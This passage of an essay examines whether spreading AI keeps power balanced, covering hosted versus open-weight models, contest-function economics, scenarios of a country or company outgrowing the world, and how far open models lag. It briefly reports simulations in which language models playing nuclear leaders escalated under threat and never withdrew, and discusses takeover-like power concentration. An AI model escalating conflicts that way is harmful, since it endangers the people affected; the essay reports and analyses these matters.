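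A provider's ability to refuse can also restrain the powerful. Segal describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even though it was using Claude in its operations in Iran. If customers could do whatever they liked with a hosted model, the armed forces could too. But citizens who benefit when a company refuses to help the government rely on that company's judgement, which they don't control.

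### Stronger models for selected customers

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because its classifiers pass cybersecurity requests to that older model. Anthropic initially gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. The company judged that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. In September, it kept the two-version arrangement for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

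OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* reports that the company offered it in a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure. By contrast, OpenAI described the recipients of its GPT-5.6 Sol preview only as trusted partners and organisations, with no requirement that they work in defence.

Limiting a powerful hacking tool to defenders may be wise, but it means a company, sometimes together with a government, decides who gets an ability that others cannot buy at any price. A small software firm without access is less able to find flaws in its own software than a large firm with access, even if both pay for the same public model.

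### What open weights change

Once a user has downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot read the user's requests, replace the model or switch it off. Someone with the right skills can also retrain the model, which restores much of the control that Buterin finds missing in proprietary software. Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so anyone running Kimi K2.7 on their own machines in June 2026 could have kept looking for software flaws throughout the suspension of Fable 5.

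But they would have needed suitable machines. A computer has to hold a model's weights in fast memory to run it at a useful speed. At half a byte per weight, a common degree of compression, 27 billion weights take up about 13.5 gigabytes. A good laptop can hold that much, and Willison was running a Qwen 3.8 model of that size on one in November 2026. A trillion weights at the same compression take up about 500 gigabytes, which requires a cluster of specialised chips or an unusually expensive workstation.

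Running AI can also be cheaper for a provider than for a private user. A provider keeps its machines busy by sharing them among many customers, whereas a private user's computer may sit idle for most of the day and then be too slow when a lot of work arrives. The computer also needs maintenance and electricity. An individual in a dispute with a large company can avoid depending on a provider by running a model privately, but will usually get a smaller model or fewer copies, and open models already trail the best closed ones.

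People who run a model on rented hardware still depend on a cloud company that can cut them off, but if they have kept a copy of the weights, they can take it to another host. Marciniak warns that this choice may be narrower than it looks, because services that seem to compete can depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier. Moving to another host resolves a dispute with the first one but does little about a chip shortage or a law that binds every host in the country.

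People who use open-weight models also depend on developers to keep releasing new ones. Meta paused its open releases and resumed them only in August 2026, with Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. Axios reported that Meta would release the weights of a larger model, a version of Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks, and described the two as the largest American open-source models. Zuckerberg also gave Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. Meta could pause again, and people with old copies would then fall further behind each time someone else released a better closed model.

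Much of the supply of open models comes from China. In July 2026, RANE's *China* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Chinese officials were discussing export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* concluded that Chinese open models were not about to disappear, but users should stop taking future releases for granted.

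The draft rules that followed on 16 October were milder than those discussions had suggested. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they would control 23 AI technologies and cover the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology. They would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The commerce ministry expected most AI technology to remain freely exportable. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban some exports outright, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data.

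The exemption gives users abroad more security for models they already have than for models they hope to get, because the government can still refuse a simplified licence. The draft also does not control access through APIs, websites and apps. Foreigners would therefore face the fewest Chinese export restrictions on access that a provider can later withdraw, and potentially more on new copies that they could keep. Public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November, so the final rules may differ.

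The table compares what users would keep under four arrangements if a supplier turned against them, assuming they have saved their own files and, where they use open weights, a spare copy of the model.

| Arrangement | What a hostile supplier can do | What the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Free app | The provider can read requests, weaken the model, ration its use or close the account. | Saved conversations and documents, and the option of trying another app. |
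| API | The provider can do all of this and raise the price. Software built around the model may stop working. | The user's own software, data and instructions, which may need changes to work with another provider's model. |
| Open weights on rented hardware | The host can raise the rent, inspect the machines or shut them down. The developer can withhold new versions. | The model and any modifications, ready to run again once the user finds another host. |
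| Open weights on the user's own hardware | The developer can withhold new versions, and chip suppliers can refuse to sell replacements or extra capacity. | A working model that the user can modify and run privately, for as long as the hardware lasts. |

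## When does a small advantage in AI decide a contest?

Most people who use open weights, or whichever version of a model a provider will sell them, have weaker AI than the best available. Spreading AI tools widely can keep power balanced only if these people can still compete with those who have the best AI. How well they can compete depends on the type of contest. A slightly slower sprinter loses to a slightly faster one nearly every time, but a slightly worse poker player still wins on many evenings.

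Economists describe this variation with a contest function, a formula that turns each side's effort or resources into its chance of winning. Gordon Tullock introduced the most popular one in work on rent-seeking, which means spending money to win a favour such as a government-granted monopoly. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, calls it the ratio form. If two sides put in efforts C₁ and C₂, side 1 wins with probability

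p₁ = C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)

With more than two sides, each side's effort is raised to the power m and added to the denominator. Effort can mean money, soldiers or hours of work, and AI multiplies it. A lawyer whose AI software makes every hour 20% more productive brings 1.2 units of effort for each unit from an equally hard-working opponent.

The exponent m measures how decisive the contest is. Equal sides each win half the time whatever m is. A side with a 20% advantage wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 67% when m is 4 and 97% when m is 20. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, explains that the outcome approaches a pure lottery as m falls towards zero, and a certain win for the side with more effort as m rises towards infinity.

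Repetition can make a small advantage decisive. Suppose two companies compete in repeated rounds, the stronger wins each round 55% of the time, and the contest ends when one of them is m rounds ahead. The stronger company wins the contest 67% of the time if m is 4 and 97% of the time if m is 20. An AI advantage too small to notice in one negotiation could therefore decide a rivalry that involves hundreds of them.

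Catching up partway also helps less when m is high. Against an opponent with 100 units when m is 3, going from 20 units to 40 raises the weaker side's chance of winning from about 1% to 6%, while going from 60 to 80 raises it from 18% to 34%. When m is 1, the first improvement raises the chance by more than the second. So a free model that helps people who are very far behind, but still leaves them far behind, could change many outcomes when m is low and very few when m is high.

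### When only the gap matters

The ratio form has an odd implication. A side that puts in nothing loses everything to an opponent who puts in a penny. That is roughly what happens to American debtors who never respond to a lawsuit. But a country that surrenders without fighting rarely loses everything, partly because the victor has to spend money finding and seizing the spoils. Hirshleifer therefore proposed a difference form, which depends on the gap between the two efforts:

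p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁)))

Here k serves the same purpose as m. Chess ratings work the same way. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%, whether both are beginners or masters.

Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited fights on an open battlefield, with full information and weapons that stay effective. He thought the difference form suited places with refuges, poor information and victors who get tired or distracted. Peace can't last under the ratio form, because when neither rival spends anything on fighting, either could go from half the prize to all of it by spending the smallest possible amount. Under the difference form, a small attack brings only a small gain, which may be worth less than what the attacker spent. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, where the prize is worth 100 to each side and k is 0.04, neither side has a reason to start fighting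 if the other doesn't.

The choice of form also affects the predicted outcome when everyone gets the same AI. Suppose one side has 12 units of effort and the other has 10, then a new tool makes both ten times as productive. Under the ratio form, each side's chance of winning stays the same, because 120 to 100 is the same ratio as 12 to 10. Under the difference form with k at 0.1, the stronger side's chance rises from 55% to 88%, because the gap grows from 2 units to 20.

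Suppose instead that the tool gives each side the same 100 extra units. Under the difference form, the stronger side's chance of winning stays at 55%, while under the ratio form with m at 1, it falls to almost 50%. Equal access can therefore help the stronger side, help the weaker side or leave the odds unchanged. A tool that multiplies what people already have threatens the balance more than one that gives everyone the same fixed benefit, such as competent legal advice.

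In 1996 Stergios Skaperdas worked out which assumptions lead to these formulas. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, lists five of them:

- The chances of winning are proper probabilities, which add up to one.
- More effort raises a side's own chance and lowers everyone else's.
- Only effort counts, so two sides that swapped efforts would also swap chances.
- A contest among some of the participants follows the same kind of rule as a contest among all of them.
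- The odds between any two participants don't depend on what a third one does.

Any function that satisfies all five conditions gives each side a share of a total, and each side's contribution to that total depends on its effort. The function must take the ratio form if only the ratio of efforts may matter, and the difference form if only the difference may matter.

The assumption that only effort counts is the hardest to accept here. Jia and colleagues point out that a judge may favour one party, or that the party with the truth on its side may find good evidence more easily. The formula can account for this by giving that party's effort extra weight. But then two sides with the same AI and the same budget no longer have equal chances, and wide access to AI does not change that weight.

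### One large actor against ninety people

Suppose one actor has 10 units of effort and 90 others have 1 unit each, so together the 90 have nine times as much as the large actor. All 91 want the same prize, and the ratio form gives each one's odds of winning it.

| Decisiveness (m) | Large actor's chance if all 90 compete separately | If 30 of the 90 pool their effort | If all 90 pool their effort |
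|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 5% | 25% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 53% | 9% | 1% |
| 3 | 92% | 4% | 0.1% |

When m is 2, the large actor counts for 10 squared, or 100, and each of the 90 people counts for 1, so the large actor wins 100 times out of 190. If the 90 people act as one with the same total resources, they count for 90 squared, or 8,100, and the large actor wins about once in 82 contests.

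Pooling makes no difference when m is 1, and it helps the large actor when m is below 1. When m is above 1, the outcome depends on whether people pool their AI. The public's total amount of AI is therefore a poor guide to whether the public can stop anyone.

The table gives the diffusion reply some support, because not everybody has to join. If a third of the people pool their effort when m is 3, the large actor's chance of winning falls from 92% to 4%. But they have to pool it well. When m is 2, 90 people who wasted nine-tenths of their combined effort would leave the large actor with a 55% chance, slightly more than if they had never organised. One obstacle to combining is that people try less hard in groups, as Ahn and colleagues found in experiments that Jia and colleagues describe.

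The figures for people competing separately also make their position look better than it is. When m is 2, each of the 90 has only about a half percent chance of winning, and if the large actor loses, the prize still goes to just one of them. This is fine if the prize is a contract, but if it is control of the government, the winner rules the other 89.

Combat gives similar results. During the First World War, Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for the rate at which two armies destroy each other, and Hwang describes two versions of them. In one, the square law, all of an army's fighters can attack at once, so each army loses people in proportion to the number of enemies still fighting. An army's strength then grows with the square of its size.

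Under Lanchester's square law, a force of ten that met 90 equally good fighters one at a time would beat them all and have about three members left. If it met them all at once, it would be wiped out, and the 90 would lose less than one person. An army half the size of its enemy needs weapons four times as effective to match it. Under Lanchester's linear law, which applies when fighters can't concentrate in this way, twice as effective is enough. Better AI can make up for small numbers in either case, but it has to be much better when the larger force can fight all at once.

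### Can rivals stay balanced without a ruler?

Hirshleifer also studied whether rivals can coexist for long without an authority over them. His examples in *Anarchy and its breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 2009), a book version of an earlier article, include countries competing for resources, gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago, gold miners facing claim jumpers, and male elephant seals fighting over females. In each case, rivals divide their effort between producing things and fighting over them. He calls this arrangement anarchy, but it can be stable rather than chaotic.

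A balance of power can collapse into hierarchy, in which somebody ends up in charge, or into "amorphy", in which nobody holds resources long enough to defend them. Fish in the open sea live in amorphy, eating what they come across without keeping a territory.

*Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) gives two conditions for anarchy to last. Fighting must have strongly diminishing returns (low enough decisiveness), and everyone's income must stay above the minimum needed to survive.

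In a simple model, decisiveness (m) determines whether a lead shrinks or grows. Suppose two rivals spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, and the outcome decides how they divide all the resources for the following year. One starts with twice as much as the other. If m is 0.5, the stronger rival has about 1.4 times as much after one year and 1.2 times as much after two. If m is exactly 1, the ratio stays at two to one. If m is 2, the stronger rival has four times as much after one year and 16 times as much after two. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, likewise concludes that success makes further success easier, so one power is likely to dominate in the long run, with an exception that depends on decisiveness.

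The income condition affects ordinary people directly, because someone who can no longer earn a living can't keep up a defence, however good their AI software is. If AI drives down the value of people's work, as Drago and Laine fear, a balance of power could fail even if small advantages didn't decide contests and everyone had the same model.

Most people live under a state rather than in anarchy, and a state permanently pools people's effort against anyone who tries to take things by force. Hirshleifer's conditions therefore apply most directly to relations between states, and to any company or faction strong enough to ignore the law. For everyone else, this combined force can itself become the danger. If ninety people combine well enough to beat the large actor 99% of the time, they have created something far stronger than that actor, and they are safe only as long as they control it.

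### Which contests are decisive?

A small advantage is decisive when traders compete on speed. When a share price moves on one exchange before another, the first trader to react takes the profit, and a trader with almost equally fast equipment who reacts a moment later gets nothing. An investor who buys a pension fund and holds it for 30 years isn't competing on speed and loses little by having slower software.

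A small advantage can matter nearly as much in military engagements. Hirshleifer notes that in Lanchester's equations the larger force, after adjusting for how well each side fights, is certain to win, which corresponds to an infinite m. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, compare generations of AI with generations of combat aircraft. They expect a small fleet of fifth-generation jets to do well against a larger fleet of second-generation ones, because a wide enough gap in quality outweighs numbers.

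But better equipment is only part of fighting well. Hwang describes a study in which Trevor Dupuy, a retired army colonel, examined 81 engagements between Allied and German forces in 1943 and 1944. Dupuy concluded that the Germans consistently got more out of their forces, and he stressed morale and leadership. Stephen Biddle later argued that how an army uses its forces can make superior numbers almost irrelevant. An army with slightly better AI may therefore not be the stronger one.

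A whole war can also be less decisive than the battles in it. *Clausewitz on Auctions* (Häfner, 2012) models each battle as an auction in which everyone pays and the highest bidder wins outright, then links the battles in a tug-of-war. The war as a whole then follows a softer contest function of Tullock's kind. In my earlier example of two companies, rounds that were not very decisive added up to a much more decisive struggle, so we can't tell how decisive a conflict will be just from how decisive a single encounter is.

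The terms of a contest can even change which side has the better AI. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Every game had a clear winner, although the rules gave victory to whoever was ahead at the end if neither side was knocked out. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against the other models when there was no deadline, but only 33% when there was one. GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% without a deadline to 75% with one. These percentages rest on a handful of games each, but they suggest that an AI advantage in one situation may not carry over to another.

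Business is harder to classify, because a small advantage doesn't always decide a contest in which one winner takes the whole prize. If customers can easily compare two products and switch between them, the slightly better one may take nearly the whole market. A small advantage can matter much less in inventing the product. Jia and colleagues describe a model by Baye and Hoppe in which companies pay for experiments, each experiment produces an idea of random quality, and the company with the best idea gets the patent. Every experiment is equally likely to produce the best idea, which gives the ratio form with m at 1, so a company that runs 20% more experiments than its only competitor wins 55% of the time.

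That result should reassure people who worry that the leading AI developer will make every discovery first, but it depends on the assumption that everyone's experiments are equally good. A company whose AI produces better ideas could win far more often than its share of the experiments would suggest.

A small advantage usually matters less in court than in markets or battles, because the facts and the law limit what money can buy. How much it matters depends partly on how predictable the court is. Jia and colleagues also describe a model by Skaperdas and Vaidya in which two parties pay for evidence and a judge weighs it. If the parties are unsure which way the judge leans, spending more improves a party's chances gradually. If they know both the judge's leaning and the standard of proof, the party whose evidence crosses the resulting threshold is certain to win. AI that predicted judges accurately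 could therefore make small advantages matter more, even if both parties had it.

Something similar applies to elections, where one extra vote wins the count but campaigns only loosely influence how people vote. Loyalties, the economy and luck also affect the result, so a slightly better campaign may still lose. Economists have modelled campaigns both as contests that the lower spender can still win and as auctions that the highest spender always wins. The view that a small campaign advantage has little effect on who wins is therefore a reasonable judgement, not an established measurement. It would be less reasonable if AI could reliably identify and persuade undecided voters.

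A small advantage in AI is less likely to decide a contest over territory with strong defences, for the reasons Hirshleifer gave. Defenders can retreat to places that are hard to reach, and an attacker has to find them, supply its own forces and hold what it takes. An attacker with a modest advantage may therefore win the open ground but still be unable to defeat the remaining defenders.

### What the formulas leave out

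Contest functions give the odds once a contest is under way. Much of what protects people in practice keeps the contest from happening.

Deterrence is the clearest case. A small country doesn't need an even chance of winning a war if it can do more damage than victory is worth to its opponent. In the worked examples above, the large actor would be foolish to fight for a prize worth less than the damage a losing opponent could still do. But deterrence can fail. In Payne's simulations, threats provoked further escalation more often than compliance, and no model accommodated its opponent or withdrew, though human leaders may behave differently.

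The law also prevents many contests. A billionaire can't legally force a neighbour to sell their house, so better AI would help only if the billionaire used it to change the law, evade it or wear the neighbour down in court. As long as courts and police enforce ownership, the gap in resources matters much less than the formulas imply.

The worked examples also treat effort as fixed in advance, but people decide how hard to fight. In another of Hirshleifer's examples, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that wants it more spends about 66, while the other spends nothing and settles for a 7% chance. The side with more reason to fight can also be the poorer one, and Hwang recounts a result from Hirshleifer's later work in which conflict can therefore make incomes more equal. People defending their homes or their right to vote may commit a much larger share of what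 they have than an opponent for whom the prize is one of many.

The biggest gap is in measurement. Jia and colleagues found much theory about contest functions but little work estimating them. Effort is hard to observe, so researchers use stand-ins such as troop numbers, casualties or money, and nobody has a good way to add morale or intelligence to the total. People also change how hard they try as a contest unfolds. To estimate contest functions from professional basketball, Jia discarded games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then tend to rest their best players. Even with good data, competing contest functions often fit about equally well.

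Hwang estimated contest functions from battles in seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War, for which researchers could compare the two armies' strength. Researchers can't yet do this for AI. Clancy and Naugle propose measuring a country's AI power by its computing capacity and the number of frontier models it has in each generation, but they describe these measures as "notional and qualitative only". Even precise measures would supply only the formula's values for effort. Estimating m would also require records of many similar contests, such as lawsuits or cybersecurity exercises, in which the two sides had AI of measurably different quality and were otherwise well matched.

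## Does the leader's advantage grow or shrink as AI spreads?

Whether the gap between the leader and everyone else widens depends on how well the leader turns resources into further progress and how quickly the others can copy it.

Buterin worries that twice the resources can bring more than twice the progress, which economists call increasing returns. Suppose a leader has 200 units of resources and a follower has 100, and each adds its yearly progress to its resources. If progress is proportional to resources, both grow at the same rate and the leader stays twice as large. But if twice the resources bring four times the progress, the leader might add 40 units in the first year, growing by 20%, while the follower adds 10, growing by 10%. The difference between their growth rates then increases every year.

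Copying works against this. In the last column of the table, the follower makes its own progress as before, and each year it also gains a fifth of the leader's lead by copying.

| Year | Leader's size relative to follower, proportional growth | Increasing returns | Increasing returns with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
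| 7 | 2.0 | 14.5 | 2.7 |

Copying shrinks the lead for three years, but then the lead grows again because the follower copies at a fixed pace while the leader's growth speeds up. These numbers are invented, but they show why a few years of catching up don't guarantee more of the same. If the follower could copy faster as the leader sped up, the gap might never widen again.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

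Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, applies increasing returns to whole economies. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, and larger countries have not grown faster because of their size. Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on more AI workers, which would produce more output, and growth would keep accelerating. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

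His illustration uses this formula:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k sets the pace of growth. The growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, as in the table's increasing-returns column, so an economy that starts twice as large reaches the explosive stage in half the time. The formula eventually gives infinite output, which is impossible, but long before then the larger economy could account for more than 99% of the total.

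That result assumes that countries neither trade nor copy one another. If they trade, the largest trading bloc grows fastest. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the countries that produce the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to leave everyone else behind.

Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past that threshold, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If US output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share of the world total would rise from 25% to a little over 70% (200 against 75). The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

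However, no country can make everything it needs. Without trade, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building the machines that make advanced chips. Davidson imagines output falling to a third of its previous level in every country. He doubts that this would stop a determined government, because an economy that doubled every year would recover in less than two years.

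He finds copying a more convincing objection. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting technology others had developed. Companies in the leading country would also want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are. American AI might, for example, show German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories. To stop this, the American government would have to block profitable sales and make its citizens poorer for a while.

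Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an alliance that extends today's export controls on AI chips. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also manage it.

The same logic could apply within a country. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winners could do the same to the remaining 25. A government could prevent such a split, but it might not if the 26 controlled it.

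Davidson considers it unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that a single company could outgrow everyone else. It would need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more machines, factories and other physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion worth. If the company started with $1 trillion and had nine months before a rival caught up, it would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson originally expected a doubling to take about a year at that stage, but he became less sceptical because a company that had first used AI to improve its AI would have much more capable systems to do the building.

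Even a country that outgrew its rivals might not be able to dominate them. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet both countries can resist American demands because they have nuclear weapons. Ordinary citizens have nothing comparable to use against a government or company whose resources have outgrown theirs.

### Does technology still leak when AI does the research?

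Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, thinks Davidson overestimates how easily others could copy the leader. In an online exchange with Davidson, he argued that people leak secrets and take products apart at human speed. If AI made one country's research 100 times faster, foreign engineers might still need months to work out how to make its latest product, which would be obsolete by then. Kokotajlo also expected fewer leaks once AI had replaced the human researchers who now know the secrets and sometimes change jobs.

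Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, because a copier starts with clues. He thought copiers learned less from spies and hackers than from the products companies sell and the results they announce. For example, OpenAI's publicity for o1, its first reasoning model, had made it much easier for others to build similar systems.

The two had been imagining different followers. Kokotajlo had in mind engineers with no comparable AI, while Davidson assumed that Europeans could use American or Chinese systems. Once they had cleared this up, Davidson conceded that German companies using Chinese AI might well be too slow to catch up. He estimated that if AI research were accelerating that fast, a six-month lead could be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and also much smarter.

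But he expected the burst of progress in AI to end eventually. If building the new factories and robots took many years after that, other countries would get AI of similar quality in time to compete. Kokotajlo thought the industrial growth would start sooner and be faster, so even a small country might win with a six-month lead if nobody attacked or blockaded it. His first example was Israel with 5% of the world's computing power, but he withdrew it because the United States had so much more that it would soon catch up.

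The size of the advantage depends largely on whether followers can use the leader's AI to copy the leader. If several companies were competing, they would probably sell followers AI for this purpose. A monopolist would have good reason to forbid this use, much as Anthropic's terms already forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models.

### Cheaper training also helps the leader

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why the falling cost of training AI needn't reduce anyone's lead, even though it seems to favour followers. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

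"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" describes an "access effect", in which reaching a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can afford it. The same improvements cause a "performance effect", in which a given amount of money buys better performance. Both effects come from cheaper chips and from better algorithms, which need fewer operations to get the same result.

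Suppose a large company spends $1 billion on training a model, a smaller one spends $100 million and a university spends $10 million. Each year, a dollar buys ten times as much effective computing as it did the year before. If the large company can train a model with some new ability today, the smaller company can do so next year and the university the year after. By then, the large company's $1 billion buys 100 times as much as it did at the start. The ability has spread to all three, but the large company is still as far ahead of the university as before.

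Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter on open models, describes much the same pattern in the market. The best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in what it calls "perpetual catch-up".

A lead shrinks when further improvement stops being useful. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a company with vastly more computing power has little left to gain there. AI that drafts routine letters may soon reach that point, if it hasn't already. But Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep their advantage in trading, litigation and other areas where people benefit from beating an opponent. This seems especially likely where a small edge decides the outcome. A leader may also stay dominant after losing its performance advantage if its customers find it hard to switch.

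In practice the leaders have increased their spending. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 by 2023. It also became more secretive, publishing details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4.

### How far behind are open models?

Open models give the best evidence on how far behind people are if they want AI that no provider can take away. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a public closed model first matched each major open model's score to when that open model became available. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

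These lags don't steadily grow or shrink. They also understate how far behind users usually are, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

How far open models lag depends on what one measures. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects its findings, also lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found lags of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to its performance on unfamiliar work.

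American models seem to have kept their lead in cybersecurity even after a strong Chinese release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But when Epoch AI measured how far the best open model lagged in cybersecurity in October, the gap was still within Amodei's range.

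The gap in capability can grow even if the lag in time stays constant. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its general index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, so a four-month lag now represents more progress than it did in 2023. Epoch AI compares the average gap in early 2026 to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

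Followers can partly make up for weaker models by running them more. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave Kimi an overall score of 55 and Opus 58. For many users, getting twice as much work for the same money is worth using a slightly weaker model. People who insist on running AI on a home computer wait longer for similar performance, though Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on one matched earlier frontier performance within a year.

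### What a three-month lag is worth

A lag measured in months matters more when the leader is improving faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models' results on many tests onto a single scale and uses it to estimate that algorithms improve about sixfold a year. At that rate, developers need only about a sixth as much computing to get the same result a year later.

When algorithms improve sixfold a year, a follower three months behind has a 1.6-fold disadvantage (6 to the power of 0.25). It can match the leader by using 1.6 times as much computing, which is expensive but possible. If algorithms improved sixfold every month, the same lag would be a 216-fold disadvantage (6 cubed), and hardly anyone could buy enough chips to make up for it. To keep the gap at 1.6-fold, the follower would have to copy each advance in about a week.

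The sixfold figure is uncertain. An older estimate of threefold a year would make a three-month lag a 1.3-fold gap. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025, which would make the gap 2-fold to 2.8-fold. One reader objected that this result relies on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods. Later developers could easily match those models with less computing, so the estimate reflects some leaders' inefficiency more than the rate at which the best methods improve.

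On any of these estimates, a well-funded follower could close a three-month lag with more computing. Sixfold a month would be 12 times the present pace, and nobody has measured anything close to that. But progress may be speeding up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected it might soon reach the point where AI progress is twice as fast as its quickest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already reached it. Doubling the pace from sixfold a year would turn a three-month lag into a 2.4-fold gap, which only followers who can spend a great deal more could manage.

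### What shortens the lag and what lengthens it

If better algorithms explain most recent progress, followers have some hope of catching up, because an idea is easier to copy than a data centre. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in models' abilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports a similar account from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that better training methods can produce a stronger model with the same amount of computing or less.

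backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post, took this as bad news for anyone hoping to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. In any case, a follower with enough chips still has to learn the methods.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how much AI developers can achieve by copying competitors that have ten times their computing power. A gap that large is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

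Publication helps followers catch up. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But even a developer that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader continued to improve. Leaders can also read whatever their followers publish.

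Researchers who change jobs take ideas both to and from the leading AI companies. The leaders have the advantage in hiring because OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs.

Distillation favours followers more clearly, because they can train on the answers of an expensive model that someone else built. Epoch AI guesses that this reduces the computing a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold, and describes the evidence as patchy. The distilled model also tends to be worse than the original. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science questions, while a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8%.

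The recent history of Chinese models is a rough test of how much their progress depends on distillation. After American developers strengthened their defences against it, China went more than two months without a new flagship model, and many people concluded that its developers had lost their shortcut. Then Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, argues that this disproves the claim that Chinese progress is all distillation, and cites Moonshot's statement that the gains in the earlier Kimi K3 came mainly from its own architecture. That is a fair objection to the word "all", but it doesn't show how much distillation contributed, because Moonshot could have collected answers before the defences were strengthened or found ways around them.

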